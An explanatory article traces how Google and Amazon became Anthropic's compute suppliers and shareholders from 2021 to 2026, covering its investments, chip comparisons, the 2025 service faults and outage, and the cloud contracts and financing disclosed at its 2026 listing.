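# Anthropic between Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services

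## How Google and Amazon became Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders, 2021 to 2024

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Researchers who had worked on GPT-3, an early large language model, founded it in January 2021. It rents computing power ("compute") from Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google and Amazon also own part of Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers and develop AI models that compete with it. Having two such suppliers may make a company harder to pressure, or it may simply make the company dependent on both.

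### Why Anthropic rents its compute

An AI developer needs compute for training and inference. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through chips and adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The developer splits this calculation across chips that constantly exchange results, so a large training run needs thousands of them in one tightly connected cluster. Inference means running the finished model for customers. It happens every time somebody sends Claude a request, so its cost grows with sales, and a developer can spread it over many separate groups of machines.

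Both jobs run on AI chips, processors that carry out many calculations in parallel. The most common kind is the GPU, originally a graphics processor, which Nvidia sells and many cloud companies rent out. Google has its own AI chip, the TPU, which it develops with Broadcom. Amazon has Trainium and a separate chip for inference, Inferentia. Both come from Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015 for a reported $370 million.

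The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) pointed out that customers could not buy the chips Google and Amazon had designed, only rent them through the designer's own cloud. Software written for one kind of chip also does not necessarily run on another. A developer that builds its systems around Nvidia's GPUs can move to another cloud with fairly little rewriting, while one that builds around Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium ties that work to a single cloud provider.

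Chips are only part of the expense, since they also need buildings, networks, cooling and a lot of electricity. Hyperscalers, the companies that rent out computing from very large data centres, spend on a scale that no start-up could match in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $13 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2024 alone, and Amazon spent $30.5 billion over the first half of that year. Fortune (2023) reported that all of Anthropic was worth nearly $5 billion in May 2023. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Developers could not always get the machines even if they had the money, and the FTC staff cited reports from 2023 of developers waiting months for servers with AI chips.

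### The four investments

Anthropic was a customer of both clouds before it took money from either. Amazon says Anthropic became a customer in 2021, and Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) dates the start of Google's work with the company to the same year.

Google invested first, putting in $300 million at the end of 2022. The news came out the following February, when the Financial Times put the resulting stake at roughly 10 per cent (Mollman, 2023). The money seems to have bought non-voting shares outright. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, lists a series of share purchases by Google, all of non-voting stock. On 3 February 2023 Google Cloud (2023) announced that Anthropic had made it its "preferred cloud provider". Google intended to build large clusters of TPUs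 and GPUs, and Anthropic planned to train and run its models on them.

Amazon followed on 25 September 2023, committing up to $4 billion. It paid $1.25 billion at once and had an option to invest another $2.75 billion by the end of the first quarter of 2024. It used the option in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Both payments were convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Such notes let the two sides put off agreeing on what the company is worth. In 2023, Anthropic had discussed a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, which some investors thought too high, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023). With Amazon's investment, AWS became Anthropic's "primary cloud provider".

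A month later, on 27 October, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that Google would invest up to $2 billion more, with $500 million upfront and $1.5 billion over time, according to Reuters' *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (2023). This too was a convertible note. Google had already invested $550 million, which probably included the original $300 million. Google received no new title with the investment, but it did have a cloud contract with Anthropic. One person familiar with the contract told Bloomberg that Anthropic had signed the multi-year agreement with Google Cloud before the financing, and that it was worth more than the investment. In November Google said that Anthropic was using a new chip, the TPU v5e, for inference.

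According to unnamed sources in the same Bloomberg report, Google knew in the summer of 2023 that Anthropic was looking for money but was reluctant to commit as much as Amazon eventually did. Some people at Google were still surprised by how closely Anthropic had embraced AWS. They also said that at the end of October, a month after Amazon had become the "primary" provider, Anthropic was running mainly on its own servers and on machines rented from Google. If that is right, "primary" initially described Anthropic's plans rather than its current use of AWS.

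On 22 November 2024 Amazon committed a second $4 billion, bringing its total to $8 billion, and AWS also became Anthropic's "primary training partner". Amazon again used convertible notes. It invested the full $8 billion between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the Amazon filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

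Much of this money was due from the start to return to the companies that supplied it. Drawing on press reports, the FTC staff put Anthropic's promised cloud spending at a minimum of $4 billion with Amazon, excluding any commitment tied to Amazon's second $4 billion investment, and $3 billion with Google, whose publicly reported investment was then $2.55 billion. On these figures, Anthropic had promised each company at least as much as that company had invested or offered in the corresponding rounds. The staff called this "circular spending" and noted that the cloud companies were, to a significant extent, investing by providing computing. One company in the study said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but the staff read internal documents as suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

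### "Preferred" and "primary"

Neither Anthropic nor its suppliers published a definition of any of the three titles, which sound like ascending ranks, and Anthropic's obligations under each are only partly known.

Google described Google Cloud as Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider", but Anthropic, in its own post that February, called it just "its cloud provider". The public commitments were limited. Google intended to build clusters that Anthropic planned to use, and neither company stated what share of Anthropic's work would run on them.

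As Anthropic's "primary cloud provider", Amazon would handle "mission critical workloads", which it said included safety research and the development of future models. Anthropic agreed to build, train and run future models on Trainium and Inferentia, to help develop later versions of those chips, and to keep supplying new models to Amazon's customers over the long term. Amazon also announced that Anthropic planned to run the majority of its workloads on AWS. Anthropic did not include that statement in its post of the same day, *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, and wrote instead that it would use Amazon's chips "in addition to existing solutions".

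Amazon's 2024 title, "primary training partner", is narrower and probably more valuable to Amazon. A cloud company can be a developer's main provider by hosting databases and answering customer requests. Training produces the next model, and a developer that trains on Trainium has to write software for it. Anthropic said its engineers were already doing this with Annapurna's chip designers and that it planned to train its most advanced models on Trainium, but it gave no minimum share or date.

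None of these arrangements was exclusive. The CMA described Amazon's supply of compute, its right to resell Claude and its licence to use Claude in its own services as non-exclusive, along with Google's supply and resale agreements. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would have access to as many as a million of Google's TPUs and reaffirmed Amazon as its primary training partner in the same announcement, which is quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic to use Google Cloud TPUs as it diversifies capacity*. In April 2026 Anthropic was still calling AWS its "primary training and cloud provider".

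The public record does not establish whether AWS supplied most of Anthropic's compute in these years. Anthropic gave the British regulator its percentages for 2023, but the regulator removed them from the published decisions for commercial confidentiality.

A non-exclusive partnership can still restrict the developer. The FTC staff studied three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Anthropic's with Google and Amazon, and found that "multiple" partnerships limited the developer's ability to share benefits with other cloud companies. The staff did not say which ones, but if at least two of the three had such terms, at least one of Anthropic's did.

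### Selling Claude through both clouds

Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI are services that let cloud customers use AI models from several developers. For a business that already keeps its data with Amazon or Google, this is the easy way to adopt Claude, because the data stays in the same cloud under the same security controls. Anthropic gains customers its own sales staff might never have reached, and the cloud company keeps a fee.

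Claude came to Bedrock in April 2023, two months after Google became Anthropic's preferred provider and five months before Amazon invested. The September investment deal turned the sales relationship with Amazon into a long-term commitment covering future models, and gave AWS customers early access to features for adapting Claude to their own data. Amazon kept a version of that privilege in 2024. For a period after each new model appeared, only AWS customers would be able to fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own examples.

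The CMA dates the agreement to sell Claude through Vertex AI to March 2024, the month Amazon completed its first $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Google began with the Claude 3 models and by October 2024 was offering the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to customers in the United States. On both platforms, Claude competed with the owner's own models, Amazon's Titan and Google's Gemini.

Sales through cloud marketplaces were small at first, bringing in 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, according to figures EconoTimes reported from the company's stock market filing.

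### What each company wanted, and what it could not do

Anthropic openly stated its motives. In February 2023 Amodei said that Google offered the performance and scale Anthropic needed to put its systems in front of more people. In September the company said that training leading models takes extensive resources, and that Amazon's money and chips would keep it at the frontier of AI research and safety work.

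Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said he expected Anthropic to make Bedrock and Trainium more useful to customers. Amazon's own developers would also build with Claude. Jassy did not mention that Amazon was behind its rivals. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of concentrated power in technology, noted that Amazon was the only one of the three big cloud companies without a large investment in a model developer. Google's executives talked more about principles. James Manyika, its head of technology and society, spoke of pursuing AI "boldly and responsibly", and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, cited Anthropic as an example of the start-ups that build on Google's infrastructure. Bloomberg gave a more commercial explanation for both companies' investments. AI developers were going to need vast amounts of computing, and a stake in one was a way to make sure that it bought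 computing from the investor. The spending commitments support this explanation.

Jai Vipra, a former research fellow at the AI Now Institute, doubted that Anthropic could take Amazon's money on these terms and remain free of its influence. Vipra said the announcement presented the deal as a matter of safe AI but really showed that "productization has taken over". Anthropic addressed formal control at the time, saying that Amazon would hold a minority stake and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would continue as before. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect some of its directors. A year later, an Anthropic spokesperson said that no investor reduced the company's "freedom to partner with others", according to Silicon Republic's *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe*.

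Amazon's and Google's notes could convert only into non-voting shares, and Google had no right to a board seat. Court filings that became public in 2025 showed that Google also could not send an observer to board meetings or own more than 15 per cent of Anthropic, Data Center Dynamics reported. Google held 14 per cent at the time.

Google and Amazon each had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but neither mentioned this in its announcements. Google's right was set out in a side letter first signed in October 2022, before its investment was public. The CMA found out about the letter in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's deal.

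## Building on two companies' chips, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic agreed in 2023 to train future models on Amazon's chips, but the first generation of Amazon's Trainium chip was poorly suited to the job. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, wrote that Amazon used it to train its own simpler models, such as those that detect credit card fraud, and to run finished models for Anthropic. Amazon intended the next version, Trainium2, for large language models, and used it to build Project Rainier, a cluster for Anthropic.

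### Project Rainier

Amazon announced the Project Rainier cluster in December 2024, within weeks of committing its second $4 billion to Anthropic. According to Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024), Rainier would contain hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips and have more than five times the computing power used for Anthropic's models at the time. It opened less than a year later. In late October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an $11 billion campus in Indiana had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in seven buildings. The campus stands on former farmland at New Carlisle, where Amazon plans 30 buildings drawing up to 2.2 gigawatts, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus*. Amazon describes Rainier as spread across several American data centres, including the Indiana site, so the reported chip count may cover more than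 that campus.

In a training cluster of this size, the links between the chips matter nearly as much as the chips. Amazon puts 16 Trainium2 chips in a server and joins four servers into a 64-chip "UltraServer" with fast cables called NeuronLinks. Nearly 500,000 chips make about 7,800 UltraServers, which a separate network connects within and between buildings. The links get slower with distance. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* lists each chip's bandwidth as 1,024 gigabytes per second inside its own server and 256 to the other servers in its UltraServer. On the outer network, it works out to about 25. Engineers therefore try to divide a model so that the chips that exchange the most data are in the same UltraServer.

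When Rainier opened, Amazon expected Claude to run on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and it has since reported passing that number. The chips are used for both training and inference, and some may be outside Rainier. SemiAnalysis estimated that each chip draws about 500 watts, so a million would draw about half a gigawatt before cooling and networking. The April 2026 agreements give capacity in gigawatts instead of chips.

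Anthropic also worked with Annapurna's designers on software for Trainium, which customers can program directly with a tool called the Neuron Kernel Interface. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's technical advice had helped make Amazon's AI infrastructure more efficient. These accounts are too general to show which features of later chips, if any, came from Anthropic.

### The million-TPU agreement

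On 23 October 2025, days before the reports of Rainier's opening, Anthropic announced that it planned to use up to one million of Google's TPUs, but it gave no minimum. It expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026 and valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars". A day earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* (2025) had cited sources who valued the deal in the "high tens of billions".

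Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud attributed the decision to the "strong price-performance and efficiency" that Anthropic's teams had seen with TPUs over several years. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, talked about demand. The company had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts worth over $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Google to access a million TPUs* (2025), Holger Mueller of Constellation Research said the deal would help Google prove its chips were useful beyond its own workloads.

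Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis saw Anthropic's growing use of TPUs as a poor sign for Amazon's Trainium chips, and UBS analyst Karl Keirstead saw signs that Google could become Anthropic's main supplier. But Anthropic reaffirmed Amazon as its "primary training partner and cloud provider" in the TPU announcement, and Amazon repeated the point to SiliconANGLE.

Anthropic's deal for Google's chips is weak evidence against Trainium, because Anthropic was growing so fast that it could have taken every chip Amazon could deliver and still needed Google's. PPC Land's *AWS activates Project Rainier with 500,000 Trainium2 chips* reported that Trainium2 was fully subscribed by the end of October. That is not strong evidence for the chip either, since so much of the demand came from Anthropic.

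### Trainium2 and Ironwood

Ironwood is the seventh generation of Google's TPU and the one Kurian named in the announcement. The figures below come from AWS's architecture page and Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits.

| | Trainium2 | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip, 8-bit numbers | 1.3 petaflops | 4.6 petaflops |
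| Peak speed per chip, 16-bit numbers | 0.67 petaflops | 2.3 petaflops |
| Memory per chip | 96 GiB | 192 GiB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 2.9 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s |
| Chips in the largest directly linked system | 64 | 9,216 |
| Peak speed of that system, 8-bit numbers | 83 petaflops | about 42,500 petaflops |

Ironwood is ahead on every line. A million Trainium2 chips have about the same peak speed as 280,000 Ironwoods, so the two "million-chip" figures are not equivalent. The difference in system size is larger still. Rainier can run calculations on more than 64 chips, but the data then has to cross the slower outer network.

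Trainium2 has more memory bandwidth relative to its computing power than Ironwood, with about 2.2 terabytes per second for each petaflop against 1.6. This helps with inference, where chips often spend more time waiting for memory than calculating. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chips have to read the model's numbers out of memory again for each one.

None of this shows which chip is cheaper to use. The cost per unit of work is the chips' hourly price divided by the work they complete in an hour, and no chip sustains its peak speed on real work. If both chips reached the same fraction of their peak speed, Trainium2 would be cheaper for work limited by arithmetic when Google charged more than about 3.5 times as much per chip-hour as Amazon. For work limited by memory bandwidth, it would be cheaper when Google charged more than about 2.5 times as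 much. At the same prices, Trainium2 can therefore be cheaper for one job and more expensive for another. Electricity and engineers' time also add to the cost.

The suppliers' claims are of little help in comparing their chips. Amazon advertised 30 to 40 per cent better price-performance for Trainium2 than for GPU servers in its own cloud, and Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, gave no figure for Google's chips.

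Amazon released Trainium3 in December 2025. Each chip has 144 GB of memory and delivers 2.52 petaflops at 8 bits, and an UltraServer holds up to 144 chips, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) recalled in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that SemiAnalysis had nicknamed the chip "the Amazon Basics TPU", after Amazon's own-brand household goods. Dotson (2026) reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that a variant for faster inference followed on 1 December 2026.

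Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. Amazon promises ten times Trainium3's computing performance, five times its memory bandwidth and systems of up to 1,152 chips, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from Amazon's annual cloud conference. A year earlier, Amazon had promised six times the performance and four times the bandwidth. Google Cloud's documentation lists TPU7x, the first Ironwood chip, as the latest TPU available to its customers.

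### Running one model on three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs as well as on Trainium and TPUs, with the same model but different software for each.

Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as JAX or PyTorch, and a compiler translates that program into instructions for a particular chip. Amazon's Neuron software converts the program into an intermediate form called HLO and then into Trainium instructions. Google's XLA compiler also produces TPU instructions from HLO. This shared stage makes it easier to move between Trainium and TPUs, and Google has helped Amazon support JAX on Trainium. Nvidia has its own tools for GPUs.

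The model also has to fit in the chips' memory. Just storing a hypothetical model's trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill at least ten Trainium2 chips or five Ironwoods. Engineers have to divide the model differently for each system, depending on which chips have fast links to each other.

Compilers rarely produce the fastest code for the operations a model repeats most, so engineers write those routines, called kernels, by hand. They use the Neuron Kernel Interface for Trainium and Pallas for TPUs. A kernel moves data in blocks from the chip's main memory into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and the best block size depends on the size of that smaller memory. A kernel tuned for a TPU is therefore not much use on Trainium. Kernels can also need revision for a new generation of the same chip. For example, each Ironwood chip appears to software as two devices, while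 some earlier TPUs appeared as one.

Even when all of this works, the results differ slightly, because computers round numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) reports 672 comparisons of models running on different combinations of hardware and software. The outputs agreed within the set tolerance in 72 per cent of them, and most of the failures came under the strictest tolerances.

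A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference between chips can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. Engineers cannot simply require identical answers from every chip, so they have to decide which differences are harmless and test for the others. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it has "strict equivalence standards" across its platforms.

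Requests come in through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and software directs each one to a group of servers with the right model and settings. An engineer who changes any part of this system has to check the change on every platform and configuration.

### Three faults in the summer of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping faults and published a detailed postmortem on 17 September. Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) is a condensed copy.

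From 5 August, one fault sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the system spread its load sharply increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent went to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message was misrouted would probably have the next one misrouted too. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. On Bedrock the peak was 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it was below 0.0004 per cent.

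Another fault affected only the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own service. A wrong setting introduced on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected.

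The third bug was hidden in Google's compiler for TPUs and took the longest to understand. Before choosing the next token, Claude's software narrows the options to the most probable ones. Sorting tokens by probability is slow when the model is spread over tens of chips, so Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. The bug sometimes caused this method to drop the most likely token.

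Anthropic's engineers had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. They traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025 they fixed this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the bug in the approximate method. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave degraded answers for almost two weeks, and Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests were probably affected. Anthropic gave no percentage for this fault either. Customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI were not affected.

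The compiler bug was hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and it could come or go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which left the company with what it called "a confusing mix of reports".

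Using several kinds of chip made the faults harder to diagnose, because complaints from one group of users did not match the experience of another. It also left Anthropic with more combinations to test. But the routing fault had nothing to do with the make of chip, and a company that used only TPUs could have run into both of the others.

Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether the flexibility was worth slower development and a worse customer experience. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. If Hearn was right, Anthropic could have avoided some of the trouble without dropping a supplier. Anthropic switched to an exact method for selecting tokens, which was slightly less efficient, and promised more sensitive quality tests that would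 run continuously on the live service.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A month later, Amazon had a serious failure of its own. Late on 19 October, Pacific time, two automated processes in its Northern Virginia region interfered with each other and erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. The database recovered about three hours later, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, but customers had trouble starting new servers and distributing traffic until the following afternoon. The disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours in all. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that users could not reach services including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Snapchat and Venmo.

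Claude stayed online during the AWS outage. Newsio's *Google and Anthropic announce cloud deal worth tens of billions of dollars* (2025) credited Anthropic's use of several clouds, as did SiliconANGLE. That is plausible, but neither outlet described any traffic moving from Amazon's machines to Google's. Servers already running in Northern Virginia kept working throughout, and Amazon's other regions did not suffer the same failure, so a well-designed service that used only AWS might also have stayed online. The million-TPU agreement cannot have helped, since Anthropic announced it three days after the outage.

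ChatGPT went down even though OpenAI did most of its computing outside AWS and its main cloud partner had long been Microsoft. A service can fail because one small component, such as a login system or a database, depends on the cloud that failed, wherever its AI chips are. Claude stayed up, which suggests that Anthropic had no such critical dependency on the parts of AWS that failed. That is little evidence of what would happen if Anthropic lost all of Amazon's capacity for a week, or lost the cluster in the middle of a training run.

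Claude had a brief failure of its own during the outage. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) records an incident on 20 October that lasted eight minutes from first notice to resolution. The company blamed a faulty update to the servers that first receive users' requests, and was still looking for the root cause when it closed the notice. *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5* (2025) records about two hours of errors two days later on Anthropic's website, programming tool and direct service for developers.

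Reliability remained a problem in 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows AI Is Straining the Digital Stack* put Claude's availability at around 98 per cent over the 90 days to 30 April, equivalent to about 43 hours of downtime. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's former head of reliability, had said that each of the three kinds of chip caused its own deployment problems, according to Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability*.

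## The contracts and shareholdings of 2026

Part of Anthropic's reliability trouble in 2026 arose because demand grew faster than its supply of machines. In April the company acknowledged that a surge of new consumers had hurt performance for free users and subscribers at peak hours. By then its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had risen to more than $30 billion, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It passed $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Demand for Claude Code and Cowork, a similar tool for office work, surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

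Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute capacity, which cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Revenue reached $17.0 billion that quarter, which Anthropic put at more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. But the short-term capacity and a $2.0 billion charge for a donation-matching programme turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

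### The April agreements

On 6 April Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027. These are in addition to the TPUs in the October 2025 agreement. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called it the company's largest compute commitment so far. Anthropic did not give a price or an exact capacity.

On 20 April, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years in return for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. It expected nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026. The agreement also covers Trainium4 and tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and includes an option on later generations of Trainium. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to what it called "certain commercial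 milestones".

The firm amounts became public when Anthropic prepared to sell shares. It filed its prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. By then, Google's minimum had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share, and trading was due to begin the next day.

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum under either contract, it has to pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. It can leave either contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

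| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 | Well over 1 gigawatt in 2026, and several more from 2027 with Broadcom |
| Minimum spending commitment | $110.0 billion | About $121.3 billion |
| Period | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Average minimum per year | $11.0 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion, including $10 billion at the listing |
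| Further funding | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Up to $20 billion until December 2030, less up to $10 billion for shares bought at the listing |
| Main condition for that funding | Compute capacity milestones | Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months |
| Share of Anthropic after the listing | 14.6 per cent, nonvoting | 13.4 per cent, nonvoting |
| Value of that share at $83 | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |

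The stakes and the sums invested come from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google both hold Class N stock, which generally carries no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

### What "primary" means now

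Anthropic still called Amazon "primary" in both April announcements, including the one about Google's chips, but Google's contract minimum is larger than Amazon's. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) spreads each minimum evenly over its contract, which makes Google's annual average 50% higher.

Google's minimum also leaves out many of the TPUs. Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom under agreements worth $161.2 billion, and *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) counts these separately from the cloud contracts. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, with delivery between 2028 and 2031.

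Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Amazon looks low for the capacity on offer. Epoch AI described $34.5 billion of debt raised to buy slightly more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. That is roughly $7 billion per gigawatt per year for the equipment alone. At the same price, 5 gigawatts would cost about $35 billion a year, more than three times the average annual minimum with Amazon. Trainium may be much cheaper, and the full 5 gigawatts will take years to arrive. Even so, Anthropic probably either expects to spend well above the minimum or has not firmly ordered most of the capacity.

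Amazon could therefore still turn out to be the larger supplier, or already be the main one for training. Anthropic has not published how it divides its work between Amazon and Google. But "primary" no longer means the cloud company to which Anthropic has promised the most money.

### How the suppliers finance Anthropic

Amazon will provide its remaining money in steps as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under their commercial agreements, so it should arrive at about the time Anthropic has new machines to pay for. Google can defer its remaining funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so a sharp fall in sales could make that funding unavailable just when Anthropic needed it. Some of Google's money also depends on conditions in compute agreements with other companies. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, and it had drawn none of this money by the end of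 June. The public versions of the contracts redact the thresholds for both companies.

Amazon's older investments are now worth far more than the sums it lent. In October, $6.2 billion of its interest-free convertible notes remained unconverted because converting them would have taken Amazon over a 12 per cent ownership cap. Google's cap is 14.99 per cent. Each company can waive its own cap, but Amazon chose not to for the listing. Full conversion would give Amazon about 1.5 billion more shares, worth $128 billion at the listing price, and raise its stake to 23.6 per cent.

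A stake of 14.6 per cent already appears to exceed a 12 per cent cap, probably because the two percentages use different share counts. Fortune's valuation of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, presumably including employee options and other shares not yet issued. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are just under 11 per cent of that total.

If notes reach maturity without converting, Anthropic has to repay the principal. Amazon can take cash or deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, but it has little reason to do either while the shares are worth so much more. Amazon could presumably make room under the cap to convert more notes by selling some of its existing shares.

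An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes a fee every quarter. Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of those fees, and pays out none of that sum in cash. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. At 9 per cent, $1 billion of postponed fees would become about $1.31 billion after three years.

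Broadcom also supports $30 billion of the debt used to finance the $34.5 billion of TPU systems. A separate company borrows from investors, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and would then cover remaining losses on the supported debt up to a limit. Most of the supported debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unsupported part pays 8.5 per cent. The guarantee explains only some of that difference, because the unsupported debt is also repaid last.

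Google provides similar backing for buildings. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic. A company called Fluidstack rents the sites from the developers and leases them to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google could pay the missed rent and take over the lease. Google also received rights to buy shares in that site's developer, TeraWulf. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose money on these guarantees but might also gain a finished data centre.

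### How investment returns as cloud spending

In the second quarter of 2026 Amazon bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, in two purchases of $5 billion each that EconoTimes found in Amazon's accounts. Anthropic can spend that money on Trainium capacity. If it does, AWS records the payments as revenue and Amazon still owns the shares. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, which would return the $10 billion in about eleven months. Google invested about $10 billion under an agreement signed in March and about $10 billion more at the listing. Anthropic's average minimum payments to Google would return that $20 billion in a little over fourteen months.

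Amazon and Google have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity before they can supply anything, so the money that comes back to them is not all profit. But unlike an ordinary shareholder, an investor that is also a supplier receives orders partly funded by its own investment. Amazon's milestone payments come closest to being circular, because new capacity can release cash that helps Anthropic pay for it.

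This matters less than it did in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic's promised spending was about the same size as the investments. Amazon and Google have now invested roughly $51 billion in total, while Anthropic's minimum spending commitments are $231.3 billion, so most of the money must come from elsewhere. Customers already provide much of it. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Some of that revenue comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which buy Claude for their own use and for their products, but Zinner's account doesn't give the amount.

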